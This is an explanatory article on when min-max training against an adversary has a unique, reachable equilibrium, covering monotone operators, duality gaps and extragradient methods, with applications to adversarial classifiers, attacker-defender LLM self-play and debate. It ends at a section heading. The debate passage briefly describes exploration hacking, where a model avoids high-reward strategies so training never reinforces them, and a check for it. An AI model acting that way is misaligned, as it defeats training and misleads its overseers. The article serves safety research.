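# When min-max robustness training has a unique, reachable solution

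## What counts as a solution when a model is trained against an adversary?

Min-max training is a family of machine-learning methods in which two optimisers pull the same objective in opposite directions. One adjusts a model to make a loss (a numerical measure of error) small. The other adjusts whatever an opponent controls, such as the pixels of an image or the wording of a prompt, to make that loss large. In general form the problem reads

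min over x ∈ X of max over y ∈ Y of f(x, y),

where x is the model's side, y is the opponent's side, and X and Y are the sets of allowed choices. The mathematics comes from game theory and goes back to John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. Its attraction for AI safety is that a guarantee against the worst y holds for every other y too.

Ordinary training minimises one function, so its ideal result is that function's lowest point. When there is an opponent, several different points could reasonably be called the ideal result. A claim that training has reached "the equilibrium" therefore means little without an explanation of which kind of equilibrium it is, whether there is only one, and why the training method should reach it.

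### Three training problems with an opponent

Adversarial training of image classifiers responds to a well-known weakness: a change to an image too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel it. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, write the objective as

min over θ of E( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(C_θ(u + δ), t) ).

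C_θ is the classifier with weights θ, u is an input whose correct label is t, δ is a change to u, L is the loss, and E averages over the data. The bound ε keeps δ small. In one experiment, no pixel value may move by more than 8/255 of its range. For each training example, an inner search looks for the δ that raises the loss the most, and an outer step then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the changed input.

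With language models the opponent is usually another language model, or the same one in a second role, that writes prompts. In Self-RedTeam, the system that Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe, an attacker rewrites a request into a prompt a, a defender gives a response d, and a reward model scores the exchange with a number r(a, d) between −1 and 1, where zero or more counts as safe. Treating −r as the loss, the objective is

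min over π_D of max over π_A of E( −r(a, d) ),

where π_A and π_D are the two policies, meaning the rules that give each possible text its probability. Liu and colleagues write it with the attacker as the outer player, an ordering that turns out to matter in some games and not in others. Nor does every such system have a single f. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, give the attacker a reward of its own, because an attacker that profits from any failure of the defender can succeed by making it produce gibberish.

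RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, normally has no opponent. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model condenses the comparisons into one score per answer, and training pushes the language model towards high scores. A single score cannot represent preferences that run in a circle. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the comparisons instead. Their objective is

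max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer from policy π to one from a rival policy π′. Whatever π gains, π′ loses, so with 1 − P as the loss this too is a min-max problem.

### Nash equilibria, minimax solutions and first-order equilibria

A Nash equilibrium, or saddle point, is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. For a pair (x₀, y₀) this means

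f(x₀, y) ≤ f(x₀, y₀) ≤ f(x, y₀) for every allowed x and y.

The definition treats the players as moving simultaneously. A minimax solution is instead the x whose worst case over all y is smallest, so the opponent moves second, after seeing x. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) point out in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* that adversarial training has this sequential form, because someone first picks a classifier and the attacker then attacks it. Game theorists also call the resulting pair of choices a Stackelberg equilibrium.

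A first-order equilibrium asks for much less. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, define it, up to a small tolerance, by the two conditions

(x − x₀)·∇ₓf(x₀, y₀) ≥ 0 and (y − y₀)·∇ᵧf(x₀, y₀) ≤ 0 for every allowed x and y.

These conditions mean that neither player can improve to first order by a small allowed move, though a large move might still help a player a lot. When f is smooth and X and Y are convex, every Nash equilibrium satisfies these conditions, and its x is always a minimax solution. But a point that satisfies the conditions need not be a Nash equilibrium, and a minimax solution need not be part of one.

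The definitions give different answers for the function f(x, y) = (x − y)², with both numbers in the interval [−1, 1]. Player x minimizes f by matching y, and player y maximizes it by moving away from x. For a given x, the best y is the end of the interval farther from x, which makes the loss (1 + |x|)². The minimax choice is therefore x = 0, with value 1. If y moves first, x copies it, so the max-min value is 0. There is no Nash equilibrium, because x would have to equal y at one, and y could then raise the loss from 0 to at least 1 by moving to an end of the interval. The first-order equilibria are exactly the points on the diagonal x = y, where both gradients vanish.

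In plain gradient descent-ascent, each player takes a small gradient step on its own objective. If x starts just below y, both move up by the same amount at each step, so the distance between them stays constant until y reaches 1 and has to stop. Then x catches up, and training ends at (1, 1) with a loss of 0. But the worst-case loss for x = 1 is 4, the highest for any x in the interval, which makes it the least robust choice.

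Other functions have similar problems. Jin and colleagues use sin(x + y), which has no Nash equilibrium even when the players compare only nearby alternatives. *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (Razaviyayn, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the function 0.2xy − cos y, for x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π. Neither of its two minimax points, (0, π) and (0, −π), satisfies the first-order conditions, so a method that stops only at first-order equilibria would not stop at a correct solution.

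Curvature is to blame in all of these. As a function of y, (x − y)² is a bowl, and a maximiser needs a dome. When f is convex in x and concave in y, and the sets X and Y are convex, closed and bounded, a Nash equilibrium exists, the order of play stops mattering, and the definitions agree on x. (Monotonicity, the subject of the next section, is the general form of this condition.)

Randomising can also restore a Nash equilibrium. In the (x − y)² game, suppose y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The best reply is x = 0, the expected loss is 1, and neither player can do better. Randomising doesn't lower the loss the minimiser can guarantee in this game, but Gao and colleagues give a two-by-two game in which it does. With their free parameter set to 1/2, the best fixed choice guarantees a loss of at most 0, while the best random mixture guarantees an expected loss of at most −1/3.

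The usefulness of a randomised solution depends on the application. A developer normally deploys one classifier rather than a random choice among several, and Gao and colleagues object to earlier existence proofs for this reason. A language model's policy, by contrast, is already a distribution over answers. If the policy is tabular, with a separate free probability for every prompt and response, the expected reward is linear in each player's probabilities. Von Neumann's theorem then applies if the number of possible texts is finite, so the order of the attacker and defender does not matter in this idealised game. Real networks compute all those probabilities from shared weights, and the objective is in general neither convex nor concave in those weights.

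### Existence, uniqueness and reach

Discussions of min-max training often conflate whether a solution exists, whether it is unique, and whether training reaches it. A solution can exist without being unique, and training can fail to reach even a unique one.

Jin and colleagues show that a minimax solution exists whenever f is continuous and the choice sets are closed and bounded, and Gao and colleagues prove the same for classifiers of a fixed architecture with bounded weights. First-order equilibria exist whenever f is smooth and the choice sets are convex, closed and bounded. A Nash equilibrium, however, may not exist even under these conditions.

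Finding a minimax solution or a Nash equilibrium is NP-hard in general. Researchers usually settle for first-order equilibria instead, but results from 2026 show that these can be hard to find too. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proves that finding them is PPAD-hard even when each player's options do not depend on the other's move. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. Kalavasis and colleagues obtain a related hardness result when each player controls a single number. They also show that a deterministic algorithm that can only query f and its gradient needs, in the worst case, a number of queries that grows like 1/√ε, where ε is now the permitted error. These results concern the hardest functions in a class, so a particular training objective may be far easier, though that has to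 be shown.

Uniqueness can refer to the game's value, the model's behaviour or its weights. A unique value is the weakest requirement, since all Nash equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value. In the preference game of Munos and colleagues, that value is always 1/2 because any policy scores 1/2 against a copy of itself.

Several policies can achieve that value. If people are indifferent between two answers and prefer both to everything else, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium policy. More generally, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if two different policies form an equilibrium with each other, each also forms one with itself. Penalising movement away from a fixed reference policy (KL regularisation) removes the ambiguity. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) restates the result of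 Munos and colleagues that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium policy. Paulus and colleagues likewise state that the game between their attacker and defender has a unique Nash equilibrium for tabular policies.

None of this makes the weights unique. A language model turns scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, and adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, also leaves its outputs unchanged. These ambiguities are harmless because they don't affect behaviour, but others do. Gao and colleagues trained a small image classifier for adversarial accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly under every allowed change. They then retrained it on the ordinary loss, letting the weights move by at most 3%. Adversarial accuracy went from 40.08% to 40.06%, while accuracy on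 unaltered images rose from 72.16% to 75.41%. The two networks are practically tied on adversarial accuracy, yet they must disagree on at least 3% of unaltered images.

A training problem is *well-posed* if it has exactly one solution and small changes to the problem change that solution only slightly. A solution is *reachable* if a stated training method provably converges to it at a useful rate.

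### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

The standard yardstick is the duality gap, also called exploitability. For a pair (x₀, y₀) it is

gap(x₀, y₀) = max over y of f(x₀, y) − min over x of f(x, y₀).

The gap at a pair of choices is the total amount the two players could gain if each made its best reply to the other's current choice. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In the (x − y)² game, the gap is 4 at (1, 1), where gradient descent-ascent stopped. For any pair of fixed choices in this game, the gap is at least 1, the difference between the minimax and max-min values.

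An example from Munos and colleagues can be worked out in full. Three equally large groups of people judge answers A, B and C. The first group prefers B to A, the second prefers A to C, the third prefers C to B, and each group is indifferent about the other two pairs. The table gives the probability that a random person prefers the row's answer to the column's.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
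| **B** | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| **C** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Suppose both players always give answer A. Each wins half the time, and each could win 2/3 of the time by switching to B. Each gain is 1/6, so the gap is 1/3. If both instead mix A and B equally, the best reply is still B, which now wins (2/3 + 1/2)/2 = 7/12 of the time, and the gap falls to 1/6. If both mix all three answers equally, every reply wins half the time, so the gap is zero and the even mixture is the equilibrium.

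In the same example, a small change in the population changes the equilibrium only slightly, as well-posedness requires. If the group that prefers B to A shrinks by a small fraction ε of the population and the other two groups grow equally, the equilibrium probabilities become 1/3 + ε/2 each for A and B and 1/3 − ε for C, so none changes by more than ε. Ordinary RLHF with a reward model would always choose A in this case, but would always choose B if that group grew slightly instead.

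*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) defines one gap for the original preference game and another for the game with the KL penalty. A policy with zero gap in the penalised game may still lose to another policy in the original game, so readers need to know which game a reported gap refers to.

### Safety arguments that assume an equilibrium

Several published safety arguments rely on these distinctions. Liu and colleagues prove that their defender answers every prompt safely at a Nash equilibrium, though they grant that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) prove a similar theorem for a stricter, sequential kind of equilibrium. They assume "for simplicity" that this equilibrium is unique and say that computing it exactly is generally intractable for large language models.

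This dependence is most explicit in work on debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge and training rewards the winner. *AI safety via debate* (2018) required training to be stable around the Nash equilibria. Otherwise the debaters might learn honesty, forget how to answer dishonest arguments, and then lose to them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) relies on training methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) designed their protocol to make honesty a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the opponent does. They say that training for this is much more stable in practice. A plausible reason is that a dominant strategy remains the right target while the opponent is still changing.

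In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out how a developer might argue that a debate-trained research agent is safe. The first of their four key claims is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium. This could fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them. One check they suggest is to freeze one debater, keep training the other against it, and see whether the frozen debater's reward drops. In the terms used here, the drop estimates one player's share of the duality gap. A large drop would show that training had not reached equilibrium, but a small drop is weaker evidence that it had, because the extra training may have missed the best reply.

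## When does monotonicity guarantee exactly one solution?

In ordinary minimisation, convexity ensures that every local minimum is global, and strict convexity ensures that there is at most one minimiser. The condition corresponding to convexity in a game is monotonicity, which applies to the two players' gradients taken together.

Write z = (x, y) for a pair of choices and Z for the set of all allowed pairs. The *game operator* is

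F(z) = (∇ₓf(x, y), −∇ᵧf(x, y)).

The minus sign is there because maximising f over y is the same as minimising −f, so each player improves by moving against its own part of F. In the game f(x, y) = (x − y)² from the previous section, both parts equal 2(x − y).

A *variational inequality* is the problem of finding a z* in Z with

F(z*)·(z − z*) ≥ 0 for every z in Z.

If z* lies in the interior of Z, moves in every direction are allowed, so the condition reduces to F(z*) = 0. On the boundary, F(z*) can be nonzero as long as no allowed move has a negative inner product with it. Because each player chooses from its own set, we can change x while holding y at y*, or the reverse, which gives the two conditions for a first-order equilibrium. The solutions of the variational inequality are therefore exactly the first-order equilibria. When each player's loss is convex in its own choice, they are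 also the Nash equilibria, a standard result that underlies the analysis in *A variational inequality framework for network games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2017).

### Monotone operators and the uniqueness proof

F is *monotone* if

(F(z) − F(z′))·(z − z′) ≥ 0 for all z and z′ in Z.

F is *strictly monotone* if the left side is positive whenever z and z′ differ, and *strongly monotone* if the left side is at least μ‖z − z′‖² for some fixed μ > 0. For a single variable, a monotone F never decreases, a strictly monotone F always increases, and a strongly monotone F has slope at least μ. Tran-Dinh (2023), in *Sublinear Convergence Rates of Extragradient-Type Methods*, lets μ take any sign in the strong monotonicity inequality and calls F *weakly monotone* when μ is negative.

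Strict monotonicity rules out a second solution, and the proof takes two lines. Suppose z₁ and z₂ both solve the variational inequality. Test each against the other:

F(z₁)·(z₂ − z₁) ≥ 0 and F(z₂)·(z₁ − z₂) ≥ 0.

Adding these gives (F(z₁) − F(z₂))·(z₁ − z₂) ≤ 0. Strict monotonicity would make this quantity positive if z₁ and z₂ were different, so they must be the same point.

Without strictness there can be many solutions, but they form a convex set: if two pairs are solutions, so is every point on the line between them. The reason is a fact called Minty's lemma, which Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Beyond Monotone Variational Inequalities*, state for continuous F on a closed convex set. When F is also monotone, the solutions are exactly the points z* with

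F(z)·(z − z*) ≥ 0 for every z in Z.

When F is monotone and continuous, z* is a solution exactly when F(z)·(z − z*) ≥ 0 for every z in Z. Every solution satisfies this condition because monotonicity gives F(z)·(z − z*) ≥ F(z*)·(z − z*) ≥ 0. Conversely, if z* satisfies the condition, then applying it at z* + t(z − z*) for small t > 0, dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero gives F(z*)·(z − z*) ≥ 0, so z* is a solution. For each fixed z, the condition is linear in z*, so it confines z* to a half-space. The solution set is the part of Z that lies in all of these half-spaces, and it is convex because Z and the half-spaces are convex.

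A monotone problem therefore has no solution, one solution or a continuum of them. So if two training runs reach different solutions and the point halfway between them is not a solution, F is not monotone.

### When a solution exists

The uniqueness proof shows only that there is at most one solution. The standard existence theorem, from Hartman and Stampacchia's *On some non-linear elliptic differential-functional equations* (1966), states that the variational inequality has a solution if F is continuous and Z is convex, closed and bounded. It doesn't require monotonicity. One proof uses the map that sends z to the point of Z nearest to z − F(z). This map is continuous and takes Z into itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, and any fixed point solves the variational inequality.

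Network weights usually have no fixed bounds, so it matters whether boundedness can go. Parise and Ozdaglar recall that it can if F is strongly monotone: a continuous, strongly monotone F on any non-empty closed convex set has exactly one solution. The idea is that strong monotonicity confines the solution to a ball. Take any z₀ in Z. For a solution z*, we have F(z*)·(z₀ − z*) ≥ 0, and combining this with strong monotonicity gives

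μ‖z₀ − z*‖² ≤ F(z₀)·(z₀ − z*) ≤ ‖F(z₀)‖·‖z₀ − z*‖,

so z* lies within ‖F(z₀)‖/μ of z₀. Cut Z down to a slightly larger ball around z₀. The theorem for bounded sets gives a solution there, the same estimate keeps it off the edge of the ball, and it therefore solves the original problem too.

With this estimate, someone who knows μ can stop training at z₀, measure the gradients there, and bound the distance to the unique solution without knowing where it is. But μ must hold over the whole region between z₀ and the solution, and for a neural network such a value is not given in advance.

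Economics has closely related results. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved that an equilibrium exists when each player's payoff is suitably concave, and that it is unique under a stricter condition called diagonal strict concavity. Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016) restate this condition in *Generalising diagonal strict concavity property for uniqueness of Nash equilibrium*. In terms of losses, it requires the game operator to be strictly monotone for some choice of positive weights on the players' losses. Rosen assumed bounded sets, but Altman and colleagues note that the uniqueness proof also works on unbounded sets if an equilibrium exists.

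### Why coupling cancels in a zero-sum game

To check monotonicity for a smooth f, differentiate F. The result is its Jacobian J, a matrix of second derivatives with four blocks:

| | Change in x | Change in y |
|---|---|---|
| **∇ₓf** | ∇²ₓₓf | ∇²ₓᵧf |
| **−∇ᵧf** | −∇²ᵧₓf | −∇²ᵧᵧf |

The diagonal blocks describe each player's own curvature, and the other two describe the coupling, meaning how one player's choice changes the other's gradient. Over a short move v, F changes by about Jv, so monotonicity requires v·Jv ≥ 0 for every v. That number depends only on the symmetric part of J, which is (J + Jᵀ)/2. Parise and Ozdaglar give the exact test for strong monotonicity: the symmetric part must have all its eigenvalues at or above some μ > 0, at every point of Z. (On a set without an interior, such as probabilities that sum to one, only directions within the set count.)

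In a zero-sum game the two coupling blocks are transposes of each other with opposite signs, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. They cancel in the symmetric part. For a move v = (u, w),

v·Jv = u·(∇²ₓₓf)u − w·(∇²ᵧᵧf)w.

This is non-negative for all u and w exactly when f is convex in x (curving upwards or flat) and concave in y (curving downwards or flat). So a zero-sum game is monotone exactly when f is convex-concave. The strength of the coupling between x and y does not affect this. For example, adding 1000xy to f changes the gradients enormously but not whether the game is monotone.

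The (x − y)² game fails this test because of y alone.

Second derivatives are convenient here but unnecessary. Rockafellar (1970), in *Monotone Operators Associated With Saddle-functions and Minimax Problems*, proved the main direction for functions with kinks, such as those that networks with ReLU units compute. In the smooth case the argument uses the fact that a convex function lies above its tangents and a concave one below:

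f(x′, y) − f(x, y) ≥ ∇ₓf(x, y)·(x′ − x)

f(x, y′) − f(x′, y′) ≥ ∇ₓf(x′, y′)·(x − x′)

f(x, y) − f(x, y′) ≥ −∇ᵧf(x, y)·(y′ − y)

f(x′, y′) − f(x′, y) ≥ −∇ᵧf(x′, y′)·(y − y′)

Adding all four inequalities cancels every value of f on the left and leaves −(F(z) − F(z′))·(z − z′) on the right. This expression therefore cannot be positive, so F is monotone. If f is strictly convex in x and strictly concave in y, at least one of the inequalities is strict whenever z and z′ differ, so F is strictly monotone. The converse follows from comparing two points that differ only in x, then two that differ only in y.

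Tangents also link F to the duality gap. In a convex-concave game, for any current pair z₀ = (x₀, y₀) and any alternative z = (x, y),

f(x₀, y) − f(x, y₀) ≤ F(z₀)·(z₀ − z).

The largest value of the left side is the duality gap. If z₀ solves the variational inequality, the right side is never positive, so the gap is zero and z₀ is a Nash equilibrium. At any other z₀, the maximum of the right side over z is an upper bound on the gap, and computing it requires only the gradients at z₀. Without convexity and concavity, the inequality can fail, and small gradients then do not bound the gap.

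For tabular policies, the expected reward is linear in each player's probabilities, so both curvature blocks are zero. The game operator is therefore monotone but not strictly monotone anywhere, so the uniqueness proof doesn't apply. A penalty such as KL regularisation adds the missing curvature.

### What changes when the game is not zero-sum

Suppose x minimises f₁ and y minimises f₂. The game operator is then (∇ₓf₁, ∇ᵧf₂), and the coupling block in the symmetric part of its Jacobian is the average of ∇²ₓᵧf₁ and ∇²ₓᵧf₂. This block is zero when f₂ = −f₁. Otherwise it is generally nonzero, and each player's own curvature has to outweigh it for the operator to be monotone.

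The game with losses f₁ = x²/2 + 2xy and f₂ = y²/2 + 2xy, where x and y lie between −1 and 1, has three equilibria: (0, 0), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each loss is strongly convex in its own player's choice, but the symmetric part of J has eigenvalues 3 and −1, so F is not monotone. At (1, −1), the losses would be minimized at x = 2 and y = −2 without the bounds, so the best allowed choices are x = 1 and y = −1. If the sign of the coupling term is changed in f₂ alone, the coupling cancels in the symmetric part of J, and (0, 0) is the only equilibrium.

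A departure from zero-sum preserves the cancellation if the added term depends on only one player's choice, because such a term has no mixed derivative. A penalty on the attacker for ungrammatical prompts is one example. An attacker reward that scores the defender's response by a different standard can break the cancellation, which is a reason for care with systems such as that of Paulus and colleagues, in which the attacker has its own reward.

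Rosen's weights can establish uniqueness in some of the remaining cases. With f₁ = x²/2 + 4xy and f₂ = y²/2 − xy, the symmetric part has an eigenvalue of −1/2, so the raw operator isn't monotone. Multiplying f₂ by 4 leaves y's best replies unchanged and makes the coupling terms 4 and −4. These cancel in the symmetric part, so the weighted operator is strongly monotone and the game has exactly one equilibrium. The unweighted test fails only because the two losses are on different scales. Reward scales in machine learning are often arbitrary, so it makes sense to try other weights when the test fails at one scale.

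Parise and Ozdaglar also use a condition that considers each player's share of (F(z) − F(z′))·(z − z′) separately. F is a *uniform block P-function* if there is a fixed η > 0 such that, for any two points z and z′, at least one player's share is at least η‖z − z′‖². The other player's share may be negative. If F is continuous and each player chooses from their own closed convex set, there is still exactly one solution. For many players connected in a network, they derive tests of the form κ₁ − κ₂w > 0, where κ₁ is the smallest own curvature, κ₂ is the strongest influence, and w is a measure of the network. Roughly, these tests guarantee a unique solution when players respond more strongly to their own choices than to everyone else's.

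### A regularised game worked in full

Most of this is visible in one small example,

f(x, y) = (μ/2)x² + xy − (μ/2)y²,

where x and y can be any real numbers. The product xy is pure conflict and the squares penalise each player for moving away from zero. The game operator is

F(x, y) = (μx + y, −x + μy).

For two points that differ by a in x and b in y, the monotonicity expression is

(μa + b)a + (−a + μb)b = μ(a² + b²).

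The two ab terms cancel, so F is strongly monotone with constant exactly μ when μ > 0. Setting F to zero gives y = −μx and x = μy. Hence x = −μ²x, so the only solution is (0, 0).

At μ = 0 the penalties disappear and F = (y, −x) is a pure rotation. It is monotone with equality everywhere. The origin is still the only equilibrium, though the general theorem no longer guarantees that. (Plain gradient training spirals away from it, which the next section takes up.)

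For negative μ, the equation F = 0 still has only the solution (0, 0), but that point is now the worst choice for each player when the other stays at 0. With y = 0, f decreases without bound as x moves away from 0, so (0, 0) is not a Nash equilibrium and the game has none. A unique point where both gradients vanish is therefore not evidence of an equilibrium unless f also has the right curvature, convex in x and concave in y. Alomar and Chavdarova (2024), in *On the Hypomonotone Class of Variational Inequalities*, use the case μ = −2, f = −x² + xy + y², as a test problem for training methods.

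The duality gap has a simple formula here. Against (x₀, y₀) the best replies are y = x₀/μ and x = −y₀/μ, which give

gap(x₀, y₀) = ((1 + μ²)/(2μ))·(x₀² + y₀²).

At a distance of 0.1 from the equilibrium, the gap is 0.01 when μ = 1 and about 0.05 when μ = 0.1. A weaker penalty lets an opponent move farther to exploit a small error. Distance from the solution and exploitability are therefore different quantities, and the factor for converting one to the other grows as μ shrinks.

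### How far the solution moves when the problem changes

Well-posedness also requires stability. Let F be strongly monotone with constant μ and solution z*. Let G be a second operator on the same Z that differs from F by at most δ everywhere, so ‖G(z) − F(z)‖ ≤ δ. If z′ is a solution for G, then

‖z′ − z*‖ ≤ δ/μ.

The proof repeats the trick of adding two inequalities. We have F(z*)·(z′ − z*) ≥ 0 and G(z′)·(z* − z′) ≥ 0, and together they give

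(G(z′) − F(z*))·(z′ − z*) ≤ 0.

Replace G(z′) with F(z′) plus an error of length at most δ, and move the error to the right:

(F(z′) − F(z*))·(z′ − z*) ≤ δ‖z′ − z*‖.

By strong monotonicity the left side is at least μ‖z′ − z*‖². Divide by μ‖z′ − z*‖ and the bound follows.

The proof does not require G to be monotone. If the gradients of an objective used in practice stay within δ of those of a strongly monotone one, the objective may have several first-order equilibria, but they all lie in a ball of radius δ/μ. Closeness in loss values is not enough, because two losses can have nearly equal values everywhere and very different gradients.

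Parise and Ozdaglar trace the basic result to work by Dafermos in 1988. Su and Xu (2025), in *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium*, state a sharper version for a family of strongly monotone problems, which depends on the change in F at only one of the two solutions. They apply such bounds to games where each player has private information and analysts have to estimate its distribution from data. In one example, two firms choose output without knowing each other's costs, and a parameter ρ between −1 and 1 sets how those costs are related. If the slope of the price curve and the curvature of the costs are both 1, changing ρ by 0.1 changes either firm's equilibrium output by at most about 0.0023.

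The same reasoning applies to training on a finite sample. If sampling error in the gradients is at most 0.001 everywhere and μ = 0.01, the solution is within 0.1 of the one for the full population. The actual distance can be smaller than this bound. In the worked example, an error of size δ moves the solution by at most δ/√(1 + μ²), which is far below δ/μ for small μ, because the rotation from the xy term also resists displacement. Plain minimisation of (μ/2)x² has no rotation, so a constant error of size δ moves the minimiser by exactly δ/μ.

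The bound δ/μ doesn't guarantee that a regularised solution lies near the unregularised one. Adding (μ/2)‖x‖² for the minimiser and subtracting (μ/2)‖y‖² for the maximiser changes F by μz. On a set whose points lie within R of zero, δ can therefore be as large as μR, which makes the bound R. Making the penalty smaller doesn't tighten the bound, because δ and μ shrink in proportion.

Regularisation can also make the loss at equilibrium differ from the worst-case loss. Subtracting (3/2)y² from the (x − y)² game changes F to (2x − 2y, 2x + y), which is strongly monotone with constant 1. The unique equilibrium is (0, 0), and x = 0 is still the minimax choice. However, the loss at equilibrium is 0, while the worst-case loss for x = 0 is 1. The penalty made the problem well-posed by discouraging the opponent from its strongest moves, so reporting robustness from such a game requires removing the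 penalty and searching for the worst case again.

### Where the conditions stop

Strict monotonicity is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. In matching pennies, x and y each show a coin, and x pays 1 if they match and receives 1 if they differ. If x shows heads with probability p and y with probability q, then x's expected payment is f = (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The monotonicity expression is zero for every pair of points, but the only equilibrium is p = q = 1/2. If q were larger, x would always show tails, and y would then switch to tails. A smaller q fails in the same way.

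This kind of uniqueness is fragile. If y has two interchangeable ways of showing heads, like an attacker with two wordings of a prompt that a defender handles identically, then any division of the probability 1/2 between them is an equilibrium. These equilibria form a line segment, as convexity of the solution set requires. A tiny bonus for one of these copies gives it the whole 1/2, and moving the bonus to the other copy moves the 1/2 too. An arbitrarily small change can therefore move the solution a long way, although the behaviour that matters, showing heads half the time, stays the same. A strongly convex penalty that treats the copies alike restores uniqueness. It also forces an equal division, because swapping the copies doesn't change the problem and so can't change its only solution.

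Strict monotonicity doesn't guarantee that a solution exists on an unbounded set. F(z) = eᶻ increases everywhere on the real line and is never zero, so the variational inequality has no solution there. Similarly, if a classifier with a single weight w already classifies an example correctly, the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ʷ) keeps falling as w grows and has no minimiser. Adding (μ/2)w² to the loss makes its gradient strongly monotone, which guarantees exactly one solution.

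A problem can also have exactly one solution without being monotone. The function x²/2 − 2cos x has derivative x + 2sin x, which decreases around x = π, so the gradient is not monotone. The derivative is still zero only at x = 0. It is positive for x between 0 and π because the sine is not negative there, and positive beyond π because x exceeds 2. Since the derivative is odd, it is negative for all x below 0. Every downhill step therefore points towards the solution, and conditions such as the weak Minty condition, covered in a later section, build on that property.

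Altman and colleagues give an example from economics in which the Jacobian test fails in this way. Two bidders divide a resource in proportion to their bids, and each pays what it bid. The game has a unique equilibrium, but they show that the test fails for every choice of Rosen's weights. With equal weights, it fails only where one of the bids is zero. The two shares always add up to one, so apart from the payments the game is zero-sum up to a constant, and the coupling cancels in the symmetric part of the Jacobian, leaving it degenerate only at those points. None of them is an equilibrium, because a bidder whose rival bids zero would always prefer to bid less and still take everything. F is strictly monotone where both bids are positive, so the two-line uniqueness proof still works.

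## Why does plain gradient training cycle, and what do extragradient and optimistic methods change?

As the previous section showed, the game f(x, y) = xy, with F = (y, −x), is monotone and has its only equilibrium at (0, 0). Plain gradient training moves away from it at every step, however small the steps are. So a training problem can have a unique solution that the standard method never reaches. Curvature in the objective can fix this, and so can a method that updates using an estimate of the gradient at the next point.

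### The update rules

Write η for the step size and k for the number of the step. *Simultaneous gradient descent-ascent*, the plain method, moves both players at once:

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − ηF(zₖ).

In the *alternating* version x moves first, and y then responds to the new x:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η∇ₓf(xₖ, yₖ)

yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + η∇ᵧf(xₖ₊₁, yₖ).

The *extragradient method*, which G. M. Korpelevich published in 1976, takes a trial step to a point ẑ, evaluates F there, and uses that value for the real step from the starting point:

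ẑₖ = zₖ − ηF(zₖ)

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − ηF(ẑₖ).

The *optimistic method*, which goes back to Popov in 1980, avoids one of the two evaluations by reusing the value of F from the previous trial point:

ẑₖ = zₖ − ηF(ẑₖ₋₁)

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − ηF(ẑₖ).

Eliminating zₖ leaves a single rule for the trial points:

ẑₖ₊₁ = ẑₖ − ηF(ẑₖ) − η(F(ẑₖ) − F(ẑₖ₋₁)).

The last term is a forecast that F will change by as much as it did the time before.

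*Anchored* methods add a pull back towards the starting point z₀, which weakens as training goes on. Sohrabi, You and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method*, combine it with the optimistic method:

ẑₖ = zₖ + βₖ(z₀ − zₖ) − γₖF(ẑₖ₋₁)

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + βₖ(z₀ − zₖ) − ηₖF(ẑₖ).

Their anchor weight is βₖ = 2/(k + 6). In one version, the real step ηₖ stays fixed at η and the trial step is slightly shorter, γₖ = (1 − βₖ)η.

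If a step leaves the set of allowed choices, each method moves back to the nearest allowed point.

### Twenty steps on f = xy

Suppose both methods start at (1, 0) with step size 0.5. The plain method moves to (1, 0.5), so the squared distance to the solution rises from 1 to 1.25. Extragradient treats (1, 0.5) as a trial point. It evaluates F there, which gives (0.5, −1), and uses that value to step from (1, 0) to (0.75, 0.5), where the squared distance is 0.8125. Every later step multiplies the squared distance by the same factor as the first, 1.25 for the plain method and 0.8125 for extragradient. For a general step size η, these factors are 1 + η² and 1 − η² + η⁴.

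| Method | Squared distance after 20 steps | Distance | Evaluations of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous descent-ascent | 86.7 | 9.31 | 20 |
| Alternating descent-ascent | 1.31 | 1.14 | 20 |
| Extragradient | 0.0157 | 0.125 | 40 |
| Optimistic | 0.00006 | 0.008 | 21 |

Alternating play keeps x² − ηxy + y² constant, so the players move around an ellipse forever without converging or diverging. Their squared distance from the origin stays between 0.8 and 1.34.

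The optimistic method wins partly because 0.5 happens to be its best step size on this game. It diverges for steps above about 0.577, while extragradient converges for any step below 1. Extragradient still beats the plain method for the same number of gradient evaluations. After 20 evaluations, or 10 steps, its distance from the solution is 0.35.

### Why looking ahead damps rotation

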